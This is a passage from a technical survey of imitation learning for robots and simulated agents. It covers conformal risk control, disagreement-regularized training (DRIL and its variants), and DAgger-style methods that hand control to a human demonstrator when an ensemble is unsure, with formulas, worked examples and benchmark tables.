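An imitator lacks this independence between cases, and retraining makes the problem worse, because a cutoff calibrated under one policy is valid only for that policy. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses this by adding a margin to the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.8 and the update can raise the score of a run from any given starting point by at most 0.1, a cutoff of 0.9 preserves the bound. But this requires a known limit on the change, and where errors compound quickly, a small change in the policy could require a very large margin.

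*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a learner knows how its own action probabilities have changed. Its method starts with a safe policy, which could be an imitator, and an optimised policy of unknown safety. For each action, it takes the smaller of the optimised policy's probability and b times the safe policy's, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The cap b is similar to 1/q in a quantilizer, but it comes from calibration data.

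Suppose the safe policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the optimised policy gives them 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, and the third action always causes harm. With b = 2, the smaller of the optimised probability and twice the safe probability is 0.10, 0.10 and 0.02 for the three actions. These values rescale to about 0.455, 0.455 and 0.091.

The method chooses b by reweighting past decisions of the safe policy. If 1,000 recorded decisions include ten harmful ones, each of those ten counts about nine times, because the action has become about nine times as likely. The estimated risk is 9.1%, or 9.9% after adding one imaginary harmful decision with the largest possible weight. The method raises b from a low value and stops before this figure exceeds the acceptable risk, so a limit of 10% gives a cap of about 2.

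Let r be the acceptable risk and B the largest possible loss. Prinster and colleagues prove that

expected loss ≤ r + max(r, B − r) × ε,

where ε limits how much, in relative terms, the chosen cap changes on average when one calibration record is replaced. With r = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 14.5%. The theorem assumes that the safe policy's own risk is at most r and that the method uses exact weights. Exact weights are too expensive to compute in practice, so the experiments used approximations.

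One experiment used a small language model to propose sequences in a simulated molecular design task. Without the cap, more than 80% of proposals soon broke the design constraints. The cap controlled this rate, and moderate limits led to slightly better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

The guarantee also assumes that the distribution of situations the learner faces does not change. In driving, for example, it corrects for a change in how the learner responds to a given view of the road, but not for the new views that appear after the car drifts towards the kerb.

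Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, accept that exchangeability fails and use the calibrated rate only as a tuning parameter. Their learner completes a run, then queries the demonstrator about states far from those already in the demonstrations. They set the distance cutoff using states that the first version of the imitator visited.

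In a simulated pushing task, Firouzkouhi and colleagues set the cutoff so that 93% of such states would prompt a question. Over all of training, the learner asked only 28% as many questions as DAgger, which asks about every state, and reached about the same best reward. The rate of questions fell because the learner improved and the demonstrations came to cover more of the states it visited. They calibrate only once because recalibrating after each update would keep the rate roughly constant.

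### Adjusting the threshold during use

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, do without exchangeability by correcting the threshold while the robot works. Their method, ConformalDAgger, puts an interval around each action that the imitator proposes. When the demonstrator supplies an action, the method checks whether it lies inside the interval and updates the interval's half-width, w:

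new w = w + (γ/p)(e − m).

Here e is 1 if the demonstrator's action fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, m is the acceptable share of actions outside the interval, γ is a step size, and p is the probability of receiving an answer at that step. If no answer arrives, w stays the same.

With m = 10%, γ = 0.01 and an answer at every step, an action outside the interval widens it by 0.009 on each side, and an action inside narrows it by 0.001 on each side. These changes balance when one action in ten falls outside. If answers come only 20% of the time, each change is five times as large to compensate.

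The guarantee follows because w cannot move far beyond B, the largest possible error. Once the interval is that wide, every action falls inside and it starts to narrow. The widening and narrowing must therefore nearly cancel in the long run. For a constant step size and a constant p, the share of actions outside after T steps differs from m by at most

(B + γ/p)/(γT).

With B = 1, γ = 0.01 and p = 0.2, the bound on the difference is more than 50 percentage points after 200 steps and falls to about one point after 10,000. A larger step size γ tightens the bound but makes the interval fluctuate more. Because answers arrive at random, the bound can hold only on average over their arrival, and the designer must know p.

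Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots run for a limited time, and their method resets the interval at the start of each episode, which lasted at most 200 steps in simulation. The bound applies to the interval, not to the decision to ask for help. The robot asks when the interval's width passes a second cutoff, which the researchers tuned by hand, so the method guarantees neither the false-alarm rate nor the miss rate.

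In a test where a real robot arm wiped a line off a whiteboard, the demonstrator switched from straight strokes to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger triggered more requests for help than a version of EnsembleDAgger that compared three samples from one policy, and its retrained policy produced a clearer zigzag.

In simulation, the demonstrator changed where a robot should put a cup. The share of steps with help from the demonstrator rose from about 20% to 60% with ConformalDAgger, but stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger, which used three policies. Disagreement is a poor signal of such a change because the policies all learned the old goal and can still agree on it. When the robot instead started from an unfamiliar position, the two methods performed about equally well.

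## Simulated experiments that train a policy to avoid disagreement

Most of the schemes so far use disagreement to interrupt an imitator while it runs. Disagreement-regularized imitation learning (DRIL), which Brantley and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead uses it during training. The imitator trains in a simulator and earns a reward for staying where an ensemble agrees. It later runs without the ensemble or a fallback, so it must learn any caution during training.

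### How DRIL turns disagreement into a reward

1. Train five policies by behavioural cloning, each on its own resampled copy of the demonstrations. This ensemble stays fixed from then on.
2. Score an action in a state by the variance of the probabilities that the five members give it.
3. Compute the scores for the demonstrator's own recorded steps and set a cutoff at a high percentile q, usually the 98th.
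4. Let the imitator act in the simulator. A step earns +1 if its score is at or below the cutoff and −1 if it is above.
5. Alternate between two updates. One uses reinforcement learning to raise the total reward, and the other is ordinary cloning on the demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning credits an action for what happens later in the run, so the imitator learns to return to familiar states instead of stopping, even if nobody demonstrated the actions that lead back. Suppose a car has drifted into an unfamiliar place with 100 steps to go. If it takes five more unfamiliar steps to get back, it earns −5 for those steps and +95 for the rest, a total of 90. If it stays away, it earns −100. The method needs an environment where the imitator can go wrong thousands of times, but it doesn't need further answers from the demonstrator or a score for the task.

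The cloning update is necessary because an ensemble can agree about an action that the demonstrator seldom takes. In an example from Brantley and colleagues, four states lie in a row and only the last one gives a reward. In the third state, the demonstrator steps back 10% of the time and otherwise goes forward. With enough data, all the members learn these probabilities, so neither action causes much disagreement. An imitator that always steps back from the third state would move between the second and third states forever and never reach the reward, yet the ensemble's disagreement would stay low. The cloning update penalises this imitator for stepping back more often than the demonstrator does.

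### A regret bound that depends on the ensemble

Brantley and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions,

regret ≤ 3uκεT.

As before, T is the length of the run and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost. Here ε is how far the optimiser may fall short of the best possible value of the training objective. The bound grows linearly with T, rather than as T² like the general bound for cloning, but it includes a coefficient κ that depends on the task and the ensemble.

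To define κ, take any set U of states. Let C(U) be the largest factor by which any policy in the class could visit a state in U more often than the demonstrator does. Let V(U) be the smallest ensemble variance for any action in any state outside U. Then κ is the minimum of C(U)/V(U) over all U. κ is small if the demonstrator covers some of the states well and the ensemble members clearly disagree about every action in the rest.

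The proof bounds the imitator's mistakes inside and outside U separately. Inside U, the mistakes also show up in the cloning loss, because the demonstrator visits those states too, and C(U) limits how much more often the imitator visits them than the demonstrator does. Outside U, the proof counts every step as a mistake. Each of these steps adds at least V(U) to the disagreement cost, so an imitator with a low total cost cannot take many. The demonstrator's policy would have a total cost of at most 2ε, and the optimiser comes within ε of the minimum, which gives the factor of 3.

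In the three-state problem where cloning does badly, C(U) is at most 1 if U contains the two states that the demonstrator visits. The variance in the third state is about 1/12, so κ is about 12. With u = 1, T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 3.6, compared with 10 for cloning. Brantley and colleagues also simulated this problem 500 times for runs of up to 500 steps. Cloning did well on average but sometimes had very high regret, whereas DRIL's regret stayed low in every trial and hardly grew with run length.

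The coefficient can also be very large. Suppose the imitator can reach one state that the demonstrator never visits, and the members' probabilities for some action there have a variance of only 0.0001. If U includes this state, C(U) is infinite. If U excludes it, V(U) is at most 0.0001 and κ is at least 10,000. With u = 1, the bound then improves on T²ε only for runs of more than 30,000 steps. An unfamiliar state where the members happen to agree therefore weakens this guarantee, and it also defeats a method that stops the imitator when disagreement passes a cutoff.

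The theorem also assumes realizability, a finite set of actions, and an optimiser that gets close to the global minimum. Reinforcement learning with neural networks does not guarantee the last of these. The theorem applies to the raw variance, whereas the experiments used rewards of +1 and −1.

### The first results, in Atari games and simulated robots

The original experiments covered six Atari games, with between 1 and 20 demonstrations from programs that had already learned to play. DRIL beat cloning in most games, often by a wide margin, and in many cases matched the demonstrator. Brantley and colleagues then removed parts of the method in three of the games, using three demonstrations each:

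| Training method | Space Invaders | Breakout | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIL with five policies | 555.7 | 286.7 | 2,033.4 |
| DRIL with dropout | 581.4 | 205.4 | 2,124.5 |
| DRIL with raw variance as the cost | 421.8 | 70.9 | 1,265.5 |
| DRIL without cloning updates | 102.1 | 78.3 | 538.4 |
| Cloning alone | 257.0 | 2.7 | 689.7 |

Removing either kind of update lowered the score in every game. Replacing the +1 and −1 with the raw variance also hurt performance. The raw variance is never negative, so every step is penalized, and Brantley and colleagues suggest that the imitator may learn to end the game early to avoid further penalties.

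DRIL had less room to improve on cloning in six simulated control tasks, such as walking and landing a spacecraft, because cloning matched the demonstrator on several of them with as few as three demonstrations. DRIL performed about as well as cloning on most of the tasks and was clearly better only on a two-legged walker with five or fewer demonstrations.

The experiments also included generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The imitator earns more reward the more closely the discriminator rates its behaviour as resembling the demonstrator's. Brantley and colleagues could not get GAIL to work on the Atari games. GAIL did somewhat better than DRIL on two of the control tasks and worse on two others.

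### An independent comparison

GAIL came out far ahead in a later comparison. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, reimplemented six imitation methods on a common base. In the revised version of the paper, from 2023, every method had the same tuning budget and ran with ten random seeds on four simulated robots. These are the average returns with 25 demonstrations:

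| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIL | 1,078 | −60 | 9 | −30 |
| Cloning | 4,698 | 5,551 | 3,272 | 4,956 |
| GAIL | 5,558 | 11,392 | 3,468 | 5,056 |

With five demonstrations, DRIL also scored below cloning on all four robots.

The original DRIL learns only from steps that the current policy has just taken. The version in this test used the common base, which also reuses stored steps from earlier policies and so usually needs less practice. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank had trained the original kind of DRIL successfully in an earlier version of their code, and they suspect that reusing stored steps causes a fundamental problem. They also used dropout instead of five separate policies, though dropout had worked well in the Atari games.

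They could not use the disagreement reward to diagnose the failure, because it rose during training even in runs where the imitator was failing at the task. One would expect the same rise from successful imitation.

### Replacing the cutoff with a running average

Ford, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Mean-Zero Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning (CMZ-DRIL)*, dropped the cutoff. They argue that a reward with only two values gives the imitator no credit for gradual progress. If disagreement is above the cutoff for every nearby action, they all earn −1, including the one that reduces disagreement the most. The right cutoff may also differ from task to task. If it is too lenient, nearly every step earns +1 and the imitator gains by prolonging the run, whereas a cutoff that is too strict rewards ending it quickly. When Ford and colleagues tried a reward that was always negative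 in a pole-balancing task, the imitator quickly left the permitted area, which ended the run.

Their replacement compares the current disagreement, u, with a running average of past disagreement, ū. (This u is the standard deviation across the ensemble, not the cost of a wrong action.)

reward = 10 × (ū − u), and then new ū = 0.99ū + 0.01u.

If the running average is 0.05, a step with a disagreement of 0.03 receives a reward of +0.2, and a step with a disagreement of 0.10 receives −0.5. The average reward stays near zero, so shortening or prolonging a run has little effect on the imitator's total reward.

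With a single demonstration of about 1,000 steps, CMZ-DRIL scored 1,690 on Half Cheetah, compared with 708 for cloning and 277 for the original reward. On Hopper, the scores were 1,140, 704 and 244, respectively. In a navigation task with five short demonstrations, the average score improved from −52.6 with cloning to −34.8 with CMZ-DRIL. Ford and colleagues estimate that their method closed about half the gap between cloning and training on the true task score.

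These tests were small, with five trials on each of the two robots. The comparison with the original reward used the 2020 paper's cutoff settings without retuning them. CMZ-DRIL's paths were closer to the demonstrator's overall, but its individual actions were clearly closer only on Half Cheetah. Ford and colleagues suggest that the reward for returning to familiar states may change individual actions while improving the run as a whole.

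A drawback of the running average is that it penalises an imitator for reaching a steady, high level of disagreement, but not for staying there. This is because, without discounting, the rewards over any stretch of time add up to 1,000 times the fall in ū.

### A racing game with images and continuous actions

In September 2026, Petrazzini and Antonelo tested DRIL in the simulated game CarRacing, which combines camera-like images with continuous actions. The original experiments had not covered this combination. Each run uses a new track. The imitator receives the last four frames, which show the track from above, and outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for throttle or brake. It earns points for covering the track and loses a few as time passes. By convention, the game counts as solved at an average score above 900.

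The study varied how the imitator chooses its actions. A Gaussian policy draws them from a bell curve, which is unbounded, so the game clips values outside the valid range. A Beta policy draws them from a distribution that covers only the valid range. The demonstrations came from two trained controllers, one of each kind, which averaged 897 and 913 points. Petrazzini and Antonelo trained imitators on either one or 20 demonstrations from each controller, using only runs that had scored above 900.

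Each ensemble had five Gaussian policies with different random initializations and resampled data. Each policy trained for 2,000 passes through its data, without early stopping, so that the policies would fit the demonstrations but extrapolate differently.

The disagreement score takes the direction of the action into account. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the five mean actions, which records how much they vary in steering, in throttle, and in both together. The score of an action a is

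u(s, a) = aᵀΣa.

If the members' steering outputs have a variance of 0.1, their throttle outputs have a variance of 0.001, and the two vary independently, then an action of 0.5 on both controls scores 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.001 ≈ 0.025. Full throttle with no steering scores only 0.001, even though the members disagree strongly about where to steer.

The score also depends on the size of the action. Doubling both control values quadruples the score, and setting both to zero always gives a score of zero. The imitator can therefore receive +1 in a completely unfamiliar place by coasting straight ahead.

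Each imitator began as a clone and then trained with DRIL for about 3 million steps. Petrazzini and Antonelo saved the version with the best ten-run average during training, which they call the peak, as well as the final version. They tested each on 100 new tracks. The average scores when the policies sampled their actions were as follows:

| Demonstrations | Imitator | Cloning | DRIL, peak | DRIL, final |
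|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, clipped Gaussian | Gaussian | 30 | 322 | 39 |
| 1, clipped Gaussian | Beta | 216 | 348 | 143 |
| 20, clipped Gaussian | Gaussian | 437 | 802 | 218 |
| 20, clipped Gaussian | Beta | 758 | 572 | 241 |
| 1, Beta | Gaussian | 75 | 341 | 184 |
| 1, Beta | Beta | 161 | 200 | 99 |
| 20, Beta | Gaussian | 137 | 720 | 240 |
| 20, Beta | Beta | 794 | 738 | 267 |

At its peak, DRIL helped most with only one demonstration. It beat the better of the two clones by 61% with the clipped demonstrations and by 112% with the others. With 20 demonstrations, it was 6% ahead in one case and 7% behind in the other. The strongest policies usually did better when sampling actions than when always taking the mean. The best one scored 802 with sampling and 423 without.

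Petrazzini and Antonelo chose the peak results by the true game score, which an imitation learner normally lacks. Without that score, a developer would probably keep the final version, which did worse than the clone it started from in five of the eight cases, including all four with a Beta imitator. Larger ensembles, wider networks and changes to the reward did not prevent the decline.

A likely reason the Beta imitators declined is that the reward carried almost no information. Their scores seldom crossed the cutoff, so nearly every step earned +1. Reinforcement learning then had little basis for preferring one action to another, but its updates kept moving the policy away from the clone. Gaussian imitators crossed the cutoff more often. The dependence on action size may partly explain this difference, since Gaussian policies often sampled values outside the valid range and Beta policies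 never did. Because the Gaussian imitators also declined, an uninformative reward cannot be the whole explanation.

The study set q at the 98th percentile throughout, so it does not show how the cutoff affects the result. About 2% of the demonstrator's own steps lie above that cutoff, so a perfect imitator would earn an average reward of about 0.96 per step, slightly less than a car that has left the track but stays where the ensemble agrees. A lower q would penalise more unfamiliar steps, but also more familiar ones.

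Other experiments provide little more information about q. Brantley and colleagues tried 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98 on Space Invaders, chose 0.98 and kept it for the other games. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank allowed any value between 0 and 1 in their search and still could not make their version work.

Petrazzini and Antonelo trained each configuration only once, so chance variation between training runs could explain some of the smaller gaps. But they reproduced the older pattern in two simpler tasks. On Breakout with one demonstration, their DRIL imitator scored 355 and the clone scored 5. On a continuous lunar lander, DRIL raised the score from 194 to 257 with one demonstration but made almost no difference with 20.

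### The case for seeking some uncertainty

DRIL penalises all disagreement, which can discourage a useful recovery if the imitator is in a bad place where the ensemble happens to agree. For example, if each step earns +1 when the ensemble agrees and −1 when it disagrees, staying there for the remaining 100 steps earns 100. Returning to the demonstrator's route through ten unfamiliar steps earns −10 + 90 = 80, so the reward favours staying.

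In *Beyond Conservatism*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about imitators that practise inside a learned world model. If the imitator avoids every situation where the model is uncertain, it collects no real data there, and the model never improves. The missing data matters when a disturbance later pushes the imitator off its usual path. Chen and colleagues prove that a model's accuracy on ordinary runs limits its error during recovery only if ordinary runs also cover the states that recovery passes through.

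Their method, RECON, trains two policies. The main policy is conservative, and its reward is the discriminator's score for resembling the demonstrator minus ten times the disagreement. Here disagreement is the spread among ten predictions of what will happen next, as in the safety filter of Seo and colleagues, not among clones of the demonstrator. The second policy, the explorer, receives

reward = resemblance to the demonstrator + 10 × disagreement × recoverability.

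RECON estimates recoverability by letting the main policy continue for five imagined steps from the state where an imagined run of the explorer ends. Recoverability is close to 1 if, in at least one of the last three steps, the behaviour looks clearly more like the demonstrator's than the main policy's usual behaviour does, and close to 0 if none of the three comes near that level. The explorer therefore seeks uncertain states from which the main policy can probably recover. In a real run of 500 steps, the explorer controls 150, in short bursts, and the main policy controls the rest. After training, only the main policy runs.

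Chen and colleagues compared RECON with CMIL, an existing method that has the same conservative policy but no explorer, on eight simulated tasks with three random seeds each. RECON raised the success rate from 41% to 100% in a maze where a ball has to build up and lose speed, and from 30% to 70% for closing a tap. It also raised a walking robot's score from 421 to 594. On the other five tasks, the two methods had success rates within five percentage points of each other or nearly equal scores.

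They then disturbed the trained policies with noise, delayed actions, sudden pushes, and changes in mass and friction. Including the undisturbed runs, RECON did better in 25 of 32 comparisons and worse in five. With delayed actions, RECON closed the tap 85% of the time and CMIL 5%. RECON succeeded more often on that task with the delay than without it, which suggests that these figures, based on three seeds, vary a good deal by chance.

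Another test removed recoverability, so the explorer sought any uncertainty. Early learning could still go well, but later performance fell, most clearly in the maze and on the walking robot. In the maze, the full method spent more of its practice near the demonstrator's path and less in distant places that had little to do with the task.

This is an argument for exploring during training, and the final policy still avoids uncertainty. Chen and colleagues did not test DRIL, so their results do not show that an explorer would fix DRIL's problems. Recoverability is also estimated with the same world model whose predictions are in doubt. In the maze, higher disagreement generally went with larger prediction errors near the demonstrator's states, but the relationship was weaker and less regular farther away. Chen and colleagues name better estimates of both uncertainty and recoverability as future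 work.

### Practice that only a simulator allows

A simulator lets researchers repeat a failure thousands of times and compare methods on the same task. It also supplies a true score. In CarRacing, this score showed a decline that the disagreement reward did not. On a real task without such a score, researchers could not have identified the peak version this way. Petrazzini and Antonelo propose looking for a replacement, such as a test on demonstrations kept out of training.

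The amount of practice is also hard to reproduce outside a simulator. The 3 million training steps in CarRacing correspond to about 3,000 runs. At ten decisions a second, that would be 83 hours of driving, with the car often leaving the road. A developer could train the policy in simulation and then move it to a real vehicle, but none of these experiments tested that transfer. RECON's tests with altered masses and delays come closest, but they were also simulated.

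The demonstrators in the DRIL experiments were all programs, mostly networks trained by reinforcement learning. People are less consistent, and Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank point out that settings tuned on demonstrations from programs do not always suit demonstrations from people. The experiments also did not measure false alarms or how quickly a person could take over, because DRIL does not include requests for human help.

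## Trials in which a demonstrator takes over when the ensemble is unsure

During training on a real robot or car, a demonstrator usually stands by and takes control when necessary. If the learner could tell when it needs help, the demonstrator would not have to watch all the time. Researchers have tested ensemble disagreement for this purpose since at least 2018.

The methods build on DAgger, a 2010 algorithm from Ross and colleagues that retrains the learner on the demonstrator's choices in the states the learner reaches. In early rounds the demonstrator may control some of the steps, because a poor learner would otherwise collect data in states that a better one never visits. Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the learned policies has regret of at most uTε plus a constant. As before, T is the length of a run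 and u is the most that one wrong action can add to its cost. The new term, ε, is the lowest average error that any single policy could have achieved on the states from all the rounds.

The theorem does not limit the damage a half-trained policy can do while it is in control during training. DAgger also needs an answer for every state, which soon tires a human driver. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) addressed both problems with SafeDAgger. A second network predicts from the camera image whether the learner's steering would differ from the demonstrator's by more than a threshold, τ. If so, the demonstrator drives, and the learner trains only on the states where this happens. In a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the demonstrator, SafeDAgger needed fewer answers than DAgger, and its learner completed more laps without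 crashing.

Zhang and Cho write that SafeDAgger inherits much of DAgger's guarantee if τ rises gradually. Once τ exceeds every possible error, the learner always drives, as it can in DAgger. But the second network would then flag no states, so the learner would receive no new labels and DAgger's theorem would not apply.

### EnsembleDAgger's two rules

Menda and colleagues argued in 2018 that no single τ suits every state. A car can safely steer a little differently from the demonstrator on an empty road, but not beside a wall. EnsembleDAgger therefore lets the learner act only if it meets two conditions:

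- **Discrepancy rule:** the squared distance between the ensemble's mean action and the demonstrator's action is at most τ.
- **Doubt rule:** the variance of the members' actions is at most χ.

The five steering policies from the earlier worked example show why both rules are useful. In the unfamiliar place, their mean was 0.06 and their variance 0.106. If the demonstrator would steer 0.07 there, the squared distance is only 0.0001, so the discrepancy rule alone would let the learner act even though the agreement is a coincidence. Suppose instead that all five policies propose 0.11 on a familiar road, but the demonstrator steers 0.50 to avoid a pedestrian. The variance is zero and the squared distance is 0.152, so only the discrepancy rule gives control to the demonstrator.

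Ideally, the permitted discrepancy would shrink as doubt grows. Menda and colleagues instead use two fixed thresholds because they are easier to interpret. A practical drawback of the discrepancy rule is that the demonstrator has to supply an action even at steps where the learner acts. With the doubt rule alone, the demonstrator could rest while the ensemble agrees.

Menda and colleagues first compared the rules on a simulated pendulum, using ten networks and a control program as the demonstrator. They set the thresholds so that both rules let the learner act in the same share of states. The states where the doubt rule let the learner act lay close to the training data, while those allowed by the discrepancy rule were scattered and included some dangerous states where the learner matched the demonstrator by chance.

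They then fixed the thresholds in advance and repeated six rounds of training 30 times. With χ = 0.001, no run left the region from which the demonstrator could still stabilise the pendulum, but some runs did with τ = 0.1 or τ = 0.05. The stricter τ reduced failures but slowed the learner's improvement.

The other test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with five networks and seven rounds of training. HalfCheetah has no defined failures, so the score was a stand-in for safety. Menda and colleagues tried five values of each threshold, 100 times each. For the same loss of score during training, the doubt rule produced a better learner than the discrepancy rule. Combining the rules kept scores during training higher than either rule alone, but improved the learner slightly and only at some settings, such as τ = 0.5 with χ = 0.05.

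Menda and colleagues gave no method for choosing τ and χ. They acknowledged that familiar states can be dangerous, because some tasks require the demonstrator to often pass close to danger.

### A threshold from people's own takeovers

Later in 2018, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues proposed *HG-DAgger*, which learns the doubt threshold from human drivers. They were concerned that people give worse examples when the car does not execute their commands, or when control keeps switching back and forth, which can feel like a delay in the steering. In HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take over and when to hand back control, and the learner trains on the person's actions while in control.

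The system records the ensemble's doubt at each takeover. After training, it sets the threshold to the average doubt over the last quarter of takeovers. Kelly and colleagues use the late takeovers because by then the learner resembles the finished policy.

The task was to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. In simulation, the finished policy collided 0.6 times per kilometre when it started from states below the threshold and 7.5 times when it started from states above it. It left the road 0.6 and 12.1 times per kilometre, respectively. When Kelly and colleagues tripled the threshold, it classed dangerous parts of the road as safe, and when they cut it to a third, it classed safe parts as dangerous.

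Kelly and colleagues also trained policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. In test drives on five layouts, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and a cloned policy collided once and left the road six times. The DAgger and cloned policies drove only about a kilometre each, and Kelly and colleagues treat the comparison as suggestive.

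These drives did not use the threshold, because the policies ran alone. Using it to trigger takeovers could be risky. Because it is an average over takeovers by a person, some of those takeovers probably happened at lower doubt, when the person already saw danger but the threshold would not yet have triggered a takeover.

### Cutoffs set from a budget

HG-DAgger also requires a person to watch constantly. In ThriftyDAgger, the operator instead chooses how often the robot should request help, and the method works out the cutoffs. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, use two scores:

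- **Novelty** is the variance among five policies trained on resampled data, averaged over the components of the action.
- **Risk** is 1 minus the estimated probability that the learner will reach the goal from its current state. A network learns this estimate from earlier runs.

The risk score is meant to catch familiar but difficult states that a doubt rule misses, such as when a ring is stuck against the peg it should slide over. The person takes over if either score exceeds its cutoff. The condition for returning control is stricter, which prevents rapid switching. The robot resumes control only when its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median of past scores.

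Suppose the target is 1% and the learner has visited 500 states, so each cutoff should have five past scores above it. If the six highest novelty scores are 0.090, 0.071, 0.064, 0.052, 0.047 and 0.041, the novelty cutoff is 0.041. If the six highest risk scores are 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88, the risk cutoff is 0.88. A new state with a novelty of 0.043 triggers a takeover even if its risk is low. After each run, the method recomputes both cutoffs.

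The target applies to each score separately. If the five novel states and the five risky ones are all different, ten of the 500 states (2%) trigger a takeover. In a simulated task with a 1% target, Hoque and colleagues measured rates of 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk, which together are nearly twice the target.

In that task, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Each method started from 30 human demonstrations and trained for 10,000 steps while a person helped through a keyboard. The comparison included LazyDAgger, a variant of SafeDAgger with a stricter condition for returning control to the robot.

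| Method | Takeovers in training | Steps under human control | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24/100 | 17/20 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48/100 | 11/20 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57/100 | 20/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73/100 | 20/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 60 | 2,555 | 49/100 | 12/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 87 | 936 | 49/100 | 18/20 |

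Both scores seem to help, since success without a person fell to 49% when either was missing. But ThriftyDAgger's takeovers lasted 49 steps on average, so the person controlled the robot 42% of the time despite the 1% target. ThriftyDAgger received about four times as much new human data as LazyDAgger, which may explain part of its advantage. SafeDAgger also used a threshold recommended for the driving task, without retuning.

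In a harder block-stacking task, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 52 of 100 runs and HG-DAgger in 56. Without its novelty score, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in only 8.

Hoque and colleagues also trained a physical surgical robot to route a cable around four pegs in a figure of eight, using camera images. After 25 demonstrations and 1,500 steps of practice, ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 12 of 15 runs, HG-DAgger in 10 and plain cloning in none. With a person available to take over, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger both succeeded in all 15. ThriftyDAgger had needed 27 takeovers in training and HG-DAgger 31, so the robot's requests for help were about as useful as a person's own decisions about when to step in.

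A budget can limit labels instead of takeovers. In *DADAgger*, Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash (2023) let the learner finish its run alone, then had the demonstrator label only the states where the ensemble's members disagreed most. On HalfCheetah, labelling 10% of the states worked about as well as labelling all of them. In a racing game, labelling the most disputed 20% led to a successful lap in every trial, compared with 40% of trials when the method chose states at random. Haridas and colleagues warn that if the members confidently agree on a wrong action, the method never requests a label for it and the learner repeats the mistake.

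### The burden on the operator

Hoque and colleagues define the operator's burden as

number of takeovers × (cost of switching + steps per takeover),

where the cost of switching is the time, in steps, that it takes to hand control over and back. With the totals in the table, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden than SafeDAgger only if each switch costs more than about ten steps. LazyDAgger is less of a burden than ThriftyDAgger at any switching cost, because it had fewer takeovers and fewer steps under human control, though its learner was worse.

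To measure the burden on people directly, Hoque and colleagues asked ten participants to supervise three simulated robots doing the ring task. Every participant tried four methods for 350 steps each. With three of the methods, participants played a card-matching game until a robot signaled for help. With the fourth, HG-DAgger, they watched all the robots and had no time for the game.

| Method | Takeovers | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
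|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | – |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

These are averages per participant. Participants reported more mental effort and frustration with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger than with the other two methods. With SafeDAgger, they felt that the robots kept signalling for help in very similar situations.

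ThriftyDAgger also needed the least human control in this study, but participants still spent 365 of 625 seconds operating robots. At the same rate per robot, five robots would keep one person busy almost all the time. The robots were still learning, so a trained fleet might need less help.

### Fitting the ensemble to the threshold

*CubeDAgger* (Kobayashi, 2026) addresses a problem that EnsembleDAgger left open, which is how to choose the threshold χ. Networks that start from different random weights may disagree by any amount, so a designer can't know in advance which χ is suitable. CubeDAgger keeps the threshold fixed and trains the ensemble to fit it.

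Training teaches the ensemble members to copy the demonstrator and adds a penalty if any member's action differs from the demonstrator's by more than the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, every member should therefore be within 0.1 of the demonstrator on the recorded states. A lower limit keeps the members from all matching the demonstrator exactly, which would leave no disagreement between them. The threshold therefore has a known meaning on the demonstrations, but the training does not force the members to disagree in unfamiliar states.

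CubeDAgger also avoids sudden changes of control, which can make a moving robot lose its balance. The robot executes a compromise between the demonstrator's command and the ensemble members' proposals, giving the demonstrator's command more weight when it differs from theirs. Slowly varying noise in the proposals makes the training data more varied.

Kobayashi tested these changes on three simulated robots with 21 random seeds each. With a loose discrepancy threshold, EnsembleDAgger's scores dropped sharply during training. A strict threshold kept scores high but produced policies that performed poorly under disturbances. Controlling the ensemble's disagreement produced more robust policies than the strict threshold did, with little loss of score during training. The complete method produced the most robust policies, and its scores usually stayed above the demonstrator's worst.

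In a physical test, one person taught a four-legged robot to scoop up three balls with a net. With EnsembleDAgger, the robot kept control early on, even while making mistakes. The operator had to exaggerate commands to exceed the discrepancy threshold, and the sudden switches led to collisions with walls. Kobayashi stopped after one trial.

CubeDAgger completed three 30-minute trials. The resulting policies scooped all three balls in 8 of 15 tests. CubeDAgger made training smoother, but it did not free the operator for other work because the operator steered throughout.

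### Alternatives to disagreement since 2025

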